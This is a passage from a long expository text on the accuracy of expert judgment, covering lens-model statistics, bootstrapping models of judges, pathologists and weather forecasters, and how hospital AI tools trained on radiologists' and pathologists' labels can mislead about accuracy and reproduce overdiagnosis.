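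| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, 80 judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same students' grades, 41 judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
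| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | — |

The figures for judges, their models and random weights are averages. In the last row, people learned the value of ellipses from their size, shape and colour, with feedback after every trial. Equal weights did better than the judges' own weights in all five rows, while random weights did better in three and worse in two. Only five of Goldberg's 29 psychologists were more accurate than equal weights.

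Equal weights are bound to beat the average random model. Suppose that M cues, all on the same scale, have an average correlation of v with the criterion and q with each other. The correlation of their sum with the criterion is

M·v / √(M + M(M−1)·q)

If v is positive and q is less than 1, this is larger than v, because the cues' separate errors partly cancel when the cues are added. Adding up many random models has the same effect, and since every cue has the same weight on average, the result is the equal-weights model.

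Random weights do well because linear predictions change little when the weights change. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80 with each other. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, as test scores and grades might, that correlation rises to 0.93. A judge's weights can therefore be quite wrong with little loss of accuracy, provided their signs are right. For the same reason, the success of a model of the judge is poor evidence that the judge knew how much each cue should count. In these five tasks, an analyst who knew only the direction of each cue could have ignored the judges and done better with equal weights.

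Choosing the cues takes more knowledge. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that the whole trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know ..." Goldberg's actuarial formula, for example, adds three of the MMPI scales and subtracts two, all with the same weight, and had a correlation of 0.44 with the diagnosis. Equal weights on all eleven scales reached only 0.34, while the best possible weights reached 0.46. Most of the improvement therefore came from leaving out six scales, and very little from fine-tuning the weights. But an actuarial formula is derived from known outcomes, and a model fitted only to judgments can't show which scales to leave out.

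Researchers also set the sign of each weight in advance. The right sign was fairly obvious for test scores and grades, but it isn't always. An equal-weights model built on the corn judges' preference for rough kernels would have repeated their mistake.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

The average C of 0.08 suggested that the psychologists knew something their linear models had missed, but for a long time nobody could find out what it was. Goldberg tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly applied to the MMPI. Only one correlated significantly with what the linear model of the diagnosis left unexplained, which is no more than chance would produce.

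Ganzach looked for the rules in the psychologists' ratings instead. He found that they responded to scatter, the spread of a patient's scores around their own average:

scatter = √Σ(X_k − X̄)²

He calculated it separately for the scales associated with psychosis and those associated with neurosis. Suppose one patient has middling scores for both mania and schizophrenia, while another has a very high score for mania and a low one for schizophrenia. Their average scores are the same, but the second patient is more likely to have a psychotic diagnosis, because the clinics treated a single strong psychotic symptom as sufficient. A weighted sum can't give extra weight to whichever score is higher.

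Ganzach then checked these rules against the diagnoses. He fitted a five-scale linear model to a separate set of about 400 patients and applied it to Meehl's 861, where its predictions correlated 0.44 with the diagnoses. Adding the two scatter measures raised the correlation to 0.46. When he fitted the models to Meehl's patients and tested them on the other set, adding scatter raised it from 0.41 to 0.45. Contamination doesn't explain the result, since the rules worked at least as well for the clean profiles. The psychologists who relied more on scatter also tended to have a higher C.

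These gains are small and don't overturn the case for simple formulas, but they show that the psychologists had some knowledge that their linear models left out. Ganzach also found a third nonlinear rule in the ratings, about how to combine the neurotic and psychotic scales, but it didn't help predict the diagnosis. A neural network trained on the same ratings could learn all three rules, and its developers would need the diagnoses to find out that the third was useless.

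### Judges whose outcomes nobody knows

Goldberg recommended bootstrapping only for situations without outcomes. He could test it only where outcomes existed, but he thought it reasonable to assume that the result would carry over. Under his equation, however, the gain depends on the judge's validity. If C is zero, the model's validity is the judge's validity divided by R_s. With the typical psychologist's R_s of 0.77, that is an improvement of 30 per cent, which would take the suicide centre's psychologist from 0.40 to 0.52. The same calculation would take a judge with a validity of 0.05 only to 0.06, and a judge whose ratings ran slightly the wrong way, at −0.10, to −0.13. Without outcomes, an analyst can't tell which of these judges they have.

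Psychiatrists, like corn judges, can rely on invalid cues. Armstrong describes a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 newly admitted patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness correlated −0.03 with assaults over the next seven days. In a hospital that kept no record of assaults, a model of these psychiatrists would have kept flagging suspicious patients, and more consistently than the psychiatrists did. Armstrong makes a similar point about journal reviewers, who he believes are biased against surprising findings. He suggests that researchers with such findings should hope reviewers stay unreliable, so that one eventually lets the paper through.

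Camerer was more optimistic in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981). He combined the results of many studies with plausible assumptions about how the terms of the equation relate to each other, and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under "almost any realistic task conditions", so people could apply it "blindly" where they had no criterion. This is a good argument that replacing a judge with a model seldom reduces accuracy much, but it doesn't show that either is accurate enough to use. The studies also needed a criterion, so they had to come from fields with recorded outcomes, where people had the best chance to learn which cues matter.

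Twenty years later Armstrong counted eleven published comparisons between experts and their models. The models were more accurate in eight and less accurate in one, and two were ties. The count depends partly on how analysts prepared the data. In one of the eight studies that favoured the models, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77 per cent of the officers at first beat their own models. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, and 72 per cent of the models beat their officers. Dawes points out that a single ratio of assets to liabilities classified more firms correctly than either the average officer or the average model.

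A model can also predict much better than the judge it imitates and still be nearly useless. In a study of three job interviewers, the models predicted clearly better than two of the interviewers and as well as the third, a gain Armstrong rates as "large". But the interviewers' own predictions correlated only about 0.06 with supervisors' later ratings of the people hired.

The models did worse than the judges in only one study, of Israeli army conscripts. Interviewers rated 26,197 conscripts' chances of success, and researchers compared the ratings with later disciplinary offences such as desertion. The interviewers' validity was only slightly higher, at 0.230 against 0.216 for their models. Armstrong's explanation is that the interviewers favoured independent conscripts, although independence had no obvious connection with discipline, and the models applied this preference every time. But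 the interviewers had been asked about success in general. Independence might have helped a soldier in ways that a record of offences doesn't show, in which case offences were a poor measure of success.

Armstrong therefore recommends bootstrapping for experts whose judgments have some validity, and he expects to find such validity mainly where experts get good feedback. That excludes many of the cases for which Goldberg intended bootstrapping, because nobody records the outcomes in those cases and the experts can't get good feedback on them.

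A recent experiment comes closer to those cases. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 1,440 Americans recruited online to forecast each month's average high temperature in three cities. One city was in the United States, one was elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one was in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. The participants weren't weather experts and got no feedback. Hardy and colleagues then replaced each person's twelve forecasts for a city with a smooth curve fitted to them.

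The curves were more accurate on average, so bootstrapping can help people who have had no feedback on a task. But the improvement was small. For participants who worked unaided, the curves reduced an average error of 16.1°F by 0.75°F. The improvement was greatest for the southern cities, and there was no clear improvement for the American ones. Averaging each forecast with those for the neighbouring months worked about as well, which suggests that the curves mostly smoothed out careless errors. Smoothing can't help someone who thinks that January is cold in Sydney, because the curve fitted to their forecasts will also show a cold January.

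Before each forecast, half the participants chose one of 18 large American cities and saw a curve of its actual temperatures. Their average error was 12.7°F, 3.4°F lower than that of the participants who saw no curve. That reduction was more than four times the improvement from bootstrapping. Seeing an American curve reduced the error by 2°F even for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, where summer falls in the opposite half of the year.

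## Pathologists and weather forecasters: which experts' judgments predict outcomes

A weather forecaster finds out within a day or so whether a forecast was right, but a pathologist who examines a cancer patient's tissue may never learn how long the patient lived. Researchers have compared both groups' judgments with the outcomes, and Karelaia and Hogarth call the pathologists' performance "abysmal" and the forecasters' "incredibly accurate". Both professions have recognised training and experience, so someone choosing judges by their credentials would have had no reason to trust one group more.

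### Three pathologists and 193 biopsies

Hodgkin's disease is a cancer of the lymphatic system, which pathologists diagnose by examining tissue under a microscope. In *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972), the psychologist Hillel Einhorn reported a study in which three pathologists examined slides from 193 patients with the disease. They rated nine features of the tissue on each slide, and then the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, and Einhorn compared the ratings with how many months each had survived.

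Dawes reports that the correlations between the pathologists' overall ratings and survival were all close to zero, and that some were in the wrong direction, with more severely rated patients tending to live longer. But the ratings of the nine features did predict survival when Einhorn combined them in a regression. The pathologists had therefore recorded useful information that was not reflected in their overall ratings.

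Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, put the pathologists' validity at −0.001. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, calculated that a linear model of the pathologists' overall ratings would have had a validity 0.01 lower. In the lens model, the linear model's validity is G·R_e, so this product was also about zero. The features did predict survival, so R_e was above zero and the problem must have been G. For the corn judges, the larger problem was a low R_e.

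Random weights did well in Dawes's comparisons, which makes a G of about zero surprising, but Dawes had given those weights the right signs. Suppose two uncorrelated features correlate with survival, one at −0.2 and the other at +0.2. Subtracting the first from the second gives a score that correlates √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 with survival. A pathologist who counts both as signs of severe disease is in effect adding them, and the sum has zero correlation with survival.

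*HODGKINS-DISEASE* (Colby, Hoppe and Warnke, 1982), a study of 659 patients at Stanford, found the best overall survival in patients with nodular sclerosis, a type of the disease in which bands of scar tissue run through the lymph node. A pathologist who took scarring for a sign of advanced disease would have wrongly expected these patients to have worse survival. Nobody knows whether Einhorn's pathologists made this mistake.

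The Stanford patients also show that slides contain only part of the information about a patient's prospects. Many tissue features correlated with how long patients went without a relapse, but age, disease stage and treatment mattered more. When Colby and colleagues analyzed all these factors together, only three tissue features still mattered: the number of lymphocytes, the fibroblasts and the amount of scarring.

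Einhorn's study has other limits. Dawes doesn't say how strongly the nine features predicted survival. Even nine useless cues fitted to 193 patients would explain about 9/192, or 5 per cent, of the variance by chance, which is a multiple correlation of 0.22. The pathologists may also have understood "severity" as a description of the tissue rather than a forecast. Kaufmann and colleagues warn about such mismatches, giving the example of asking a doctor whether a patient has cancer and then scoring the answer by whether anyone detected a tumour. If so, the ratings could have described the tissue well and still been useless as labels for predicting survival.

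Dawes took the study as his best illustration of a general rule that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. Karelaia and Hogarth's data offer some support. In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to find or assess the cues themselves reached an average validity of 0.62, compared with 0.46 when researchers gave them the values. Their matching was also higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.67. The two sets of tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

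If Dawes is right, developers should think about which of an expert's judgments to collect. A model trained to reproduce the pathologists' severity ratings would have learned nothing useful about survival, but their ratings of single features would have been useful together with the survival records.

### Forecasts of temperature, rain and hail

The 1997 study by Thomas Stewart and the meteorologists Paul Roebber and Lance Bosart included only four forecasters, two experts and two students. The forecasters made real forecasts, and Kaufmann and colleagues list the correlations between those forecasts and the weather that followed.

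| Forecast | Days | Cues | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum temperature, 24 hours | 169 | 12 | 0.96 |
| Minimum temperature, 12 hours | 178 | 13 | 0.96 |
| Precipitation, 12 hours | 149 | 24 | 0.74 |
| Precipitation, 24 hours | 150 | 24 | 0.71 |

In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, by Stewart, Roebber and Bosart, the temperature forecasts account for 92 per cent of the variance in temperature, and the 24-hour precipitation forecasts for about half of the variance in precipitation. In an earlier study by Stewart and other colleagues, seven meteorologists looked at 75 radar scans of storms and judged how likely each storm was to produce hail. Their judgments correlated 0.43 with what happened, accounting for 18 per cent of the variance. How well these forecasters predicted the weather depended heavily on what they were asked to forecast.

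A correlation of 0.96 also makes the forecasters look more skilful than they were, because temperature is partly easy to predict. Summer days are warmer than winter days, and tomorrow is usually much like today. Meteorologists therefore compare forecasts with a simple rule, such as repeating yesterday's temperature, and calculate a skill score:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecasts) / (mean squared error of the simple rule)

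If the rule is typically wrong by 6°F and the forecaster by 3°F, the forecaster's skill is 1 − 3²/6² = 0.75. A forecaster who did no better than the rule would have a skill of zero, though their forecasts could still correlate highly with the temperature.

Most other experts whom psychologists have tested fall between the pathologists and the temperature forecasters. Kaufmann and colleagues list these results, among others:

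| Judges | What they predicted | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 13 executives, managers and sales staff | Advertising pages sold by *Time* magazine | 0.75 |
| 20 teachers | Kindergarten children's reading comprehension at the end of the year | 0.56 |
| 9 nuclear medicine physicians | Coronary artery disease, as shown by angiography | 0.47 |
| 6 polygraph interpreters | Whether a person had committed a theft | 0.23 |
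| 38 security analysts | Returns on securities | 0.12 |
| 30 psychologists and psychiatrists | Violence by psychiatric patients in their first week in hospital | 0.12 |
| 18 psychologists and case managers | Violence by prisoners in their first six months | −0.01 |

Many of these studies were small, and a correlation from 33 prisoners or 30 securities could easily be wrong by 0.2 or more. Still, the correlations vary far too much for chance alone to explain. The executives and the security analysts both worked in business and made numerical predictions, but one group's predictions were useful and the other's were nearly worthless.

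### Experts and novices in 259 tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth pooled 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006 that had enough data for the lens-model equation. The papers covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. The models of the judges had an average validity of 0.64.

These figures come from the February 2007 working paper. The version that *Psychological Bulletin* published in 2008 covers a slightly different collection of 249 tasks, and some averages changed. For example, for tasks in which judges had no chance to practise, achievement fell from 0.44 to 0.41 and matching fell from 0.70 to 0.63.

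The average validity of 0.55 is encouraging, but it is based mostly on laboratory experiments in which students and other novices often judged from only two or three cues. Experts took part in just 27 of the tasks.

| Average over tasks | Novices (200 tasks) | Experts (27 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Matching, G | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Predictability, R_e | 0.81 | 0.74 |
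| Residual correlation, C | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Validity of the model of the judge, G·R_e | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The experts matched their tasks significantly less well than the novices did, though the difference in achievement was not statistically significant. The two groups had different tasks, so this result doesn't show that expertise makes judgment worse. The novices had also usually practised the task they were tested on, usually with feedback. At least 127 of the 200 tasks with novices must have been among the 186 tasks that included practice. For those 186, Karelaia and Hogarth used the results from the last block of trials, after an average of about 100 trials.

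When Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for task difficulty, the gap in matching between experts and novices disappeared. The experts were then more consistent than the novices, but no more accurate. This is awkward for developers who train models on experts' judgments, because without outcome data they can measure only consistency.

However, the adjustment may have hidden some of the experts' knowledge. Karelaia and Hogarth measured difficulty by R_e and C, and treated C as a feature of the task. But C also depends on what the judge knows. If each group's averages are put into the lens-model equation, C adds about 0.06 to the experts' achievement and 0.01 to the novices'. Comparing experts and novices with the same C removes this advantage. The advantage also helps explain why replacing the judge with a linear model improved validity by an average of 0.11 for novices and only 0.01 for experts.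 Kaufmann and Wittmann, who pooled a different set of studies, found no clear evidence that this gain depends on expertise.

### Corrections to the pooled figures

Kaufmann and colleagues object that earlier reviews corrected only for sampling error, the random variation that comes from studying a small number of people. Unreliable measurements also lower a correlation. If a physician rates the same case differently on two days, or if the hospital's record of the outcome contains errors, the observed correlation is smaller than the one that perfect measurement would show:

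observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the criterion)

Researchers also lose information when they reduce a continuous outcome to two categories, such as success and failure. When Kaufmann and colleagues corrected for these problems, the average validity rose from 0.40 to 0.53 in medicine and from 0.50 to 0.55 in business.

They also left out every study that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn during the task, because people at work often get neither. Doctors may not learn how a patient fared if the patient switches doctors or doesn't return, and managers may not know whether the feedback they receive is accurate. The exclusions left 31 studies with 49 tasks. The researchers also criticised Karelaia and Hogarth for comparing experts with novices without separating fields such as medicine and business, since expertise might help in some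 fields and not in others.

The criticism about feedback is strong, because a student who has just practised with feedback is a poor stand-in for a doctor who never hears what happened. The corrections for measurement error need more care. Correcting for errors in the outcome record is fair to the judges, who are not responsible for them. Correcting for a judge's own unreliability gives the validity he would have if he were perfectly consistent, which may be useful for theory but isn't the validity of the labels he actually produces. Corrections of this kind divide the measured validity by a reliability, so the pathologists' validity of zero would stay at zero.

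The medical average is also a poor guide to any particular kind of doctor, because Kaufmann and colleagues weighted each task by its number of judges. Einhorn's three pathologists get 3/258 of the weight, while the 123 physicians in one intensive care study get almost half.

### Predictable tasks and useful feedback

The psychologist James Shanteau, who had studied livestock judges and auditors, argued in *Competence in Experts* (1992) that psychologists had paid too much attention to experts and too little to their tasks. He listed experts who had performed well in research, such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and grain inspectors, and others who had performed poorly, such as clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and stockbrokers. Doctors, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they did well at some tasks and badly at others.

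The good performers tended to judge things, while the poor ones tended to judge human behaviour. The good performers' tasks were also more repetitive, more predictable and easier to break into parts, and they had feedback and decision aids available. Shanteau's occupations mostly fit this pattern, but he drew up the list of task features after sorting the occupations by performance, so the list is better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

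Predictability and feedback appear to matter far more than the other items on Shanteau's list. The corn judges examined a great many ears, and an ear is an object that doesn't change while the judge looks at it. They had also broken the task into parts and had a scorecard as a decision aid. On these points they should have been excellent, but the ears gave little information about yield, and the judges seldom saw what a particular ear produced. Temperature forecasters work with something that changes constantly, which counts against them on the list, but they have informative cues and see the result the next day.

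Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached much the same two conditions in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although they had started from opposite positions. Kahneman was known for his research on errors in judgment, and Klein for studying people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions quickly without comparing options. They agreed that an intuitive judgment deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. The first condition corresponds roughly to a high R_e, and the second lets people raise their G.

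A task can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn the odds because the odds are stable. Kahneman and Klein also pointed out that a professional can meet the conditions for some tasks and not for others. A pathologist may have good reason to be confident about whether a slide shows Hodgkin's disease, because colleagues and further tests can confirm the diagnosis, but may never have had the chance to learn which slides belong to patients who die early.

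Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for recognising typhoid before symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between them. The frequent, clear feedback he received seemed to confirm his skill, but his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

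Even accurate feedback may not improve judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people judged better when they learned the outcome of each case, after adjusting for initial performance and differences between the tasks. In an uncertain task, a good rule often gives a wrong answer. If a rule works seven times out of ten, someone who changes rules after every failure will abandon it when they should have kept it.

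Task information, which tells people how the cues are related to the outcome, did help. This may be why a curve of real temperatures in one American city improved the forecasts that Hardy's participants made for other cities. Professional forecasters have a great deal of such information, including computer models that have already combined many of the cues. Their accuracy comes partly from these tools, not from experience alone. However, the laboratory studies lasted about a hundred trials, so they can't rule out that people learn from outcomes over years of daily practice.

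### Confidence and seniority

Without outcomes to check, people tend to judge an expert by how sure the expert seems, which can be misleading. Kahneman learned this in the 1950s as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, when he helped assess candidates for officer training by watching groups of them work together on an obstacle course. He and his colleagues felt they could see who would make a good leader. Reports from the training school showed that their predictions were little better than guesses, but they felt just as sure about the next group.

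Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that people feel confident when their information forms a coherent picture. Coherence is a poor guide to accuracy because pieces of information can agree without being independent. For example, a candidate who talks a lot may also seem energetic and decisive, and an assessor may feel that he has three reasons for his judgment when he has little more than one. Confidence can be informative when someone has checked it, but the check requires data on outcomes, such as how often it rained on the days when a forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance of rain.

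Seniority is a more plausible sign of accuracy, since learning a difficult task requires experience. In Grebstein's Rorschach study, the more sophisticated clinicians did match the task better. But when 30 psychologists and psychiatrists used case material on 40 male psychiatric patients to predict violence in the first week, their judgments had a correlation of only 0.12 with the outcome. In another study, 14 students with case material on 40 men and the same number of cues reached 0.24. With only 40 patients, the difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that students are better, but professional training brought no obvious advantage on this task. Years of experience do little to improve these predictions if clinicians never find out which patients became violent.

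Very consistent experts may be somewhat more likely to work in a predictable field, but their consistency is little evidence that they have learned the right weights. In Karelaia and Hogarth's field studies, judges were more consistent where the outcome was more predictable (the correlation between R_s and R_e was 0.52 over 45 tasks), but matching had no significant relation to predictability.

### Must experts agree with each other?

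Einhorn again used pathologists as his example in *Expert Judgment: Some Necessary Conditions and an Example* (1974), where he looked for conditions of expertise that a researcher could check without knowing outcomes. An expert has to identify, measure and combine cues, and he argued that real experts should do each of these in much the same way. If two people give different answers to the same question, at least one of them must be wrong. Einhorn presented agreement as necessary for expertise but did not claim it was sufficient.

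The argument is most convincing for measurement, because if pathologists can't agree on whether a slide shows a certain kind of cell, their records of that cell can't all be accurate. *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease* (Holman, Matz and colleagues, 1983) compared nine pathologists using kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond chance. The pathologists agreed comparatively easily on whether nodules and lacunar cells were present. This is useful to know when relying on someone to record these features, but it doesn't show how much weight the features should have in predicting survival.

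For the final judgment, whether agreement is necessary depends on how accurate the experts are. Suppose that two judges each have a validity of ρ. The rules of correlation then set a minimum for the correlation r between their judgments:

r ≥ 2ρ² − 1

If their errors are independent of each other, the correlation will be ρ². The table gives both figures for three of the validities reported above.

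| Validity of each judge, ρ | Example | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Temperature forecasts | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.74 | Precipitation, 12 hours | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.47 | Coronary artery disease | −0.56 | 0.22 |

Two temperature forecasters who are both this accurate have to agree closely. When validity is below about 0.71, the lowest possible correlation between two judges is negative, so both can be useful without agreeing at all. In such fields, dismissing experts because they disagree would be a mistake, and averaging their judgments would be especially worthwhile.

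Two judges whose ratings correlate at r cannot both have a validity (correlation with the outcome) above √((1 + r)/2). If r is 0.2, the limit is 0.77. A developer can therefore use disagreement to reject a claim that all the experts are highly accurate, but even close agreement doesn't establish that they are accurate.

Einhorn's requirement that experts weight the cues similarly is even stricter and harder to defend. When cues overlap, two people can rely on different ones and reach nearly the same judgments. The requirement would also exclude anyone who had found a better cue than their colleagues used. In Iowa in 1904, for example, a panel chosen for agreement would have consisted of people who trusted the scorecard.

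## Five hospital AI tools trained on experts' labels

Developers of medical AI often choose labellers for their qualifications and experience, and then test the finished tool against labels from the same people. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent most of 2019 watching managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital evaluate five such tools. Most of the managers also read scans, so they knew the work the tools were meant to do. The developers' accuracy figures had helped attract them to these five, which they then tested in pilot studies in their own department.

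| Tool | Source of the labels | Claimed accuracy | What the hospital compared it with | What the pilot found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour: outlines three regions of a tumour on an MRI scan | One of four experts drew each outline, and a neuroradiologist revised and approved it | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for the three regions | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist | It marked scalp and irrelevant brain tissue and missed important parts of the tumour |
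| Bone age: estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray | Average of three paediatric radiologists | 0.989 | Average of two paediatric radiologists | It often differed from the radiologists |
| Chest triage: sorts chest X-rays by disease so that radiologists can read urgent ones first | Four radiologists with 4 to 28 years' experience | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | Below expectations |
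| Mammogram: marks abnormal regions as malignant or benign | Biopsies within 120 days of the mammogram | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Mainly one breast radiologist | The tool and the radiologist both made many errors |
| Breast ultrasound: puts a lesion in one of four categories, from benign to probably malignant | Pathology, or a physician's diagnosis a year later if there was no biopsy | 0.88, about 0.05 above the average expert | Mainly one radiologist, with pathology or a three-month follow-up for some cases | No clear benefit, and it seemed to slow radiologists down |

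None of the tools met the managers' expectations. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the pilot results without accuracy figures, so it is unclear how far each tool fell short. The tools are also several years old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The problem the managers ran into when they tried to explain the results is still relevant.

### What AUC measures

For four of the tools, the claimed accuracy is an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen scan with the disease higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The brain tumour figures are Dice scores, which measure how much the tool's outline overlaps with the expert's (twice the shared volume, divided by the sum of the two volumes).

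A developer calculates an AUC by comparing the tool's outputs with labels that mark which scans show the disease. If those labels are radiologists' opinions, the AUC measures how well the tool agrees with those radiologists.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The radiologists who label the scans find 80 of the 100 and wrongly label 90 of the 900 healthy patients as ill. One tool copies the radiologists exactly, and another is always right about the disease. For a tool that answers only yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of positive cases it calls positive and the share of negative cases it calls negative.

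| | AUC against the radiologists' labels | AUC against the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the radiologists | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Tool that is always right | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The tool that is always right scores 0.72 against the labels because only 80 of the 170 patients labelled ill are ill. A hospital that saw only the first column would buy the worse tool. Claims that a tool outperforms radiologists have the same weakness when the labels are a panel's average opinion, because the tool may simply be closer to that average than most individual radiologists are.

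### The hospital's labels

The pilots mostly used the opinions of the hospital's own radiologists instead of the developers' labels. A poor result could therefore mean that the tool was wrong about the patients, or only that two groups of radiologists read scans differently. For example, radiologists estimate bone age by matching an X-ray to the images in a medical atlas, and they don't all use the same atlas. The managers wondered whether the bone age tool had learned a different standard from theirs. One manager said, "I have no idea how good we are," referring to the hospital's own experts.

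The brain tumour tool had clearly made mistakes, since it included the scalp in its outline, which no standard for outlining a tumour does. But when the managers looked at their own neuroradiologist's outline, they found patchy areas in the core of the tumour and described very different ways they would have drawn it. The outline followed the hospital's protocol, and one manager concluded that the protocol might not be a good standard.

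The hospital went ahead with further work on the three tools whose labels rested only on expert opinion (brain tumour, bone age and chest), while the future of the two breast tools was unclear. The managers had sensible reasons for trying these tools, but the reasons are not evidence that the tools are accurate. For breast cancer, the managers knew that pathology and long-term follow-up would give a better test, and they were uncomfortable drawing conclusions without one. There was no such test for tumour outlines, and the existing way of measuring tumours was so poor that one manager thought almost anything would be an improvement. The chest tool would only change the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so some false alarms were tolerable.

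### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the managers' difficulties by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is knowledge that someone can write down, such as the diagnosis recorded for a scan. Know-how is the practical skill that experts use to reach a diagnosis, especially when they are unsure. For example, a radiologist who sees a doubtful spot on a mammogram compares it with the patient's earlier images, considers her age and family history, and may order an ultrasound or ask a colleague, but the label records only the conclusion.

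Labellers who see only the image can't use most of this know-how. The managers discovered that the radiologists who read mammograms for the developers' study had not seen any earlier images. The developers had withheld them so that the radiologists and the software would have the same information. In ordinary practice, radiologists regard failing to check earlier images as malpractice.

The purpose of those readings is not entirely clear. The 2021 study lists biopsies as the source of the mammogram tool's labels. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, describe what seems to be the same tool, but write that its developers tested it against labels from a panel of radiologists who each looked at a single mammogram. Biopsies may have supplied the labels, while the panel supplied the human scores that the tool beat. If so, the labels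 were reasonably good, but the tool's lead of 0.11 was over radiologists working without their usual information.

Giving experts only the information the software gets is a fair way to compare the two on a narrow task, but a poor way to make labels, because removing cues lowers R_e. The Rorschach clinicians, for example, estimated IQ less accurately when they couldn't read what the patients had said. If radiologists instead label a mammogram after seeing the patient's whole record, the tool can still learn whatever part of their conclusion shows in the mammogram.

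Lebovitz and colleagues therefore recommend training tools on labels that reflect experts' know-how. This would probably help, but they did not compare any diagnoses with what later happened to patients, so we can't tell from their study how much the extra checks improve radiologists' accuracy. They note that radiologists sued over a wrong diagnosis can defend themselves by showing that they followed professional procedure. That may be fair to the radiologist, but a standard procedure isn't necessarily accurate, and Holden's corn judges also had long training and an established procedure.

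### Pathologists and overdiagnosis

More information would not correct a label that describes the wrong thing. A pathologist who examines a tissue sample usually has the final say on whether a patient has cancer, and developers treat that diagnosis as the correct answer for software that reads mammograms or photographs of moles. Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that AI trained this way will reproduce overdiagnosis.

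Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. *Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) attributes it to cancers that never grow, or that grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. A pathologist who calls such a tumour cancer has read the slide correctly, because the cells meet the definition of cancer, but it is a mistake to treat that label as a forecast of harm.

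Google Health researchers announced software that was better than radiologists at finding breast cancer on mammograms. Shortly afterwards, Adamson and Welch described the consequences in the Miami Herald article *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*. The labels came from pathologists' readings of biopsies, and software trained this way learns to find whatever pathologists call cancer, including harmless cases. If it also picks up subtler abnormalities than radiologists do, doctors will order more biopsies, and pathologists will have to judge more borderline tissue. Riboldi (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, adds that doctors may request more tests because AI makes reading images faster and cheaper. The software would be more consistent than human readers, but this would not help it distinguish dangerous tumours from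 harmless ones.

Pathologists also disagree most about borderline tissue. *Progress in Medicine* (2015) reports a study by Joann Elmore and colleagues in which agreement on the diagnosis was 96 per cent for invasive breast cancer but 48 per cent for atypia, cells that look abnormal but are not cancerous. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspected melanomas. All eight agreed in only 424 cases, or 54 per cent, and they disagreed especially often about early melanomas.

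How much harm this would do depends on how common overdiagnosis is, which researchers dispute. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports a British study of more than 57,000 women, in which an estimated 3.7 per cent of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed. If that is right, the problem in British breast screening is modest. But a tool that reproduced the pathologists' labels perfectly would still label those cases as cancer, and the estimate is for existing screening, not for software that finds subtler abnormalities.

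### What panels, adjudication and biopsies repair

Developers can improve labels in several ways, each of which helps with a different fault. Averaging a panel's labels or taking a majority vote resolves disagreement but does not correct errors the labellers share. If the labellers all see only one image, they all lack the same information.

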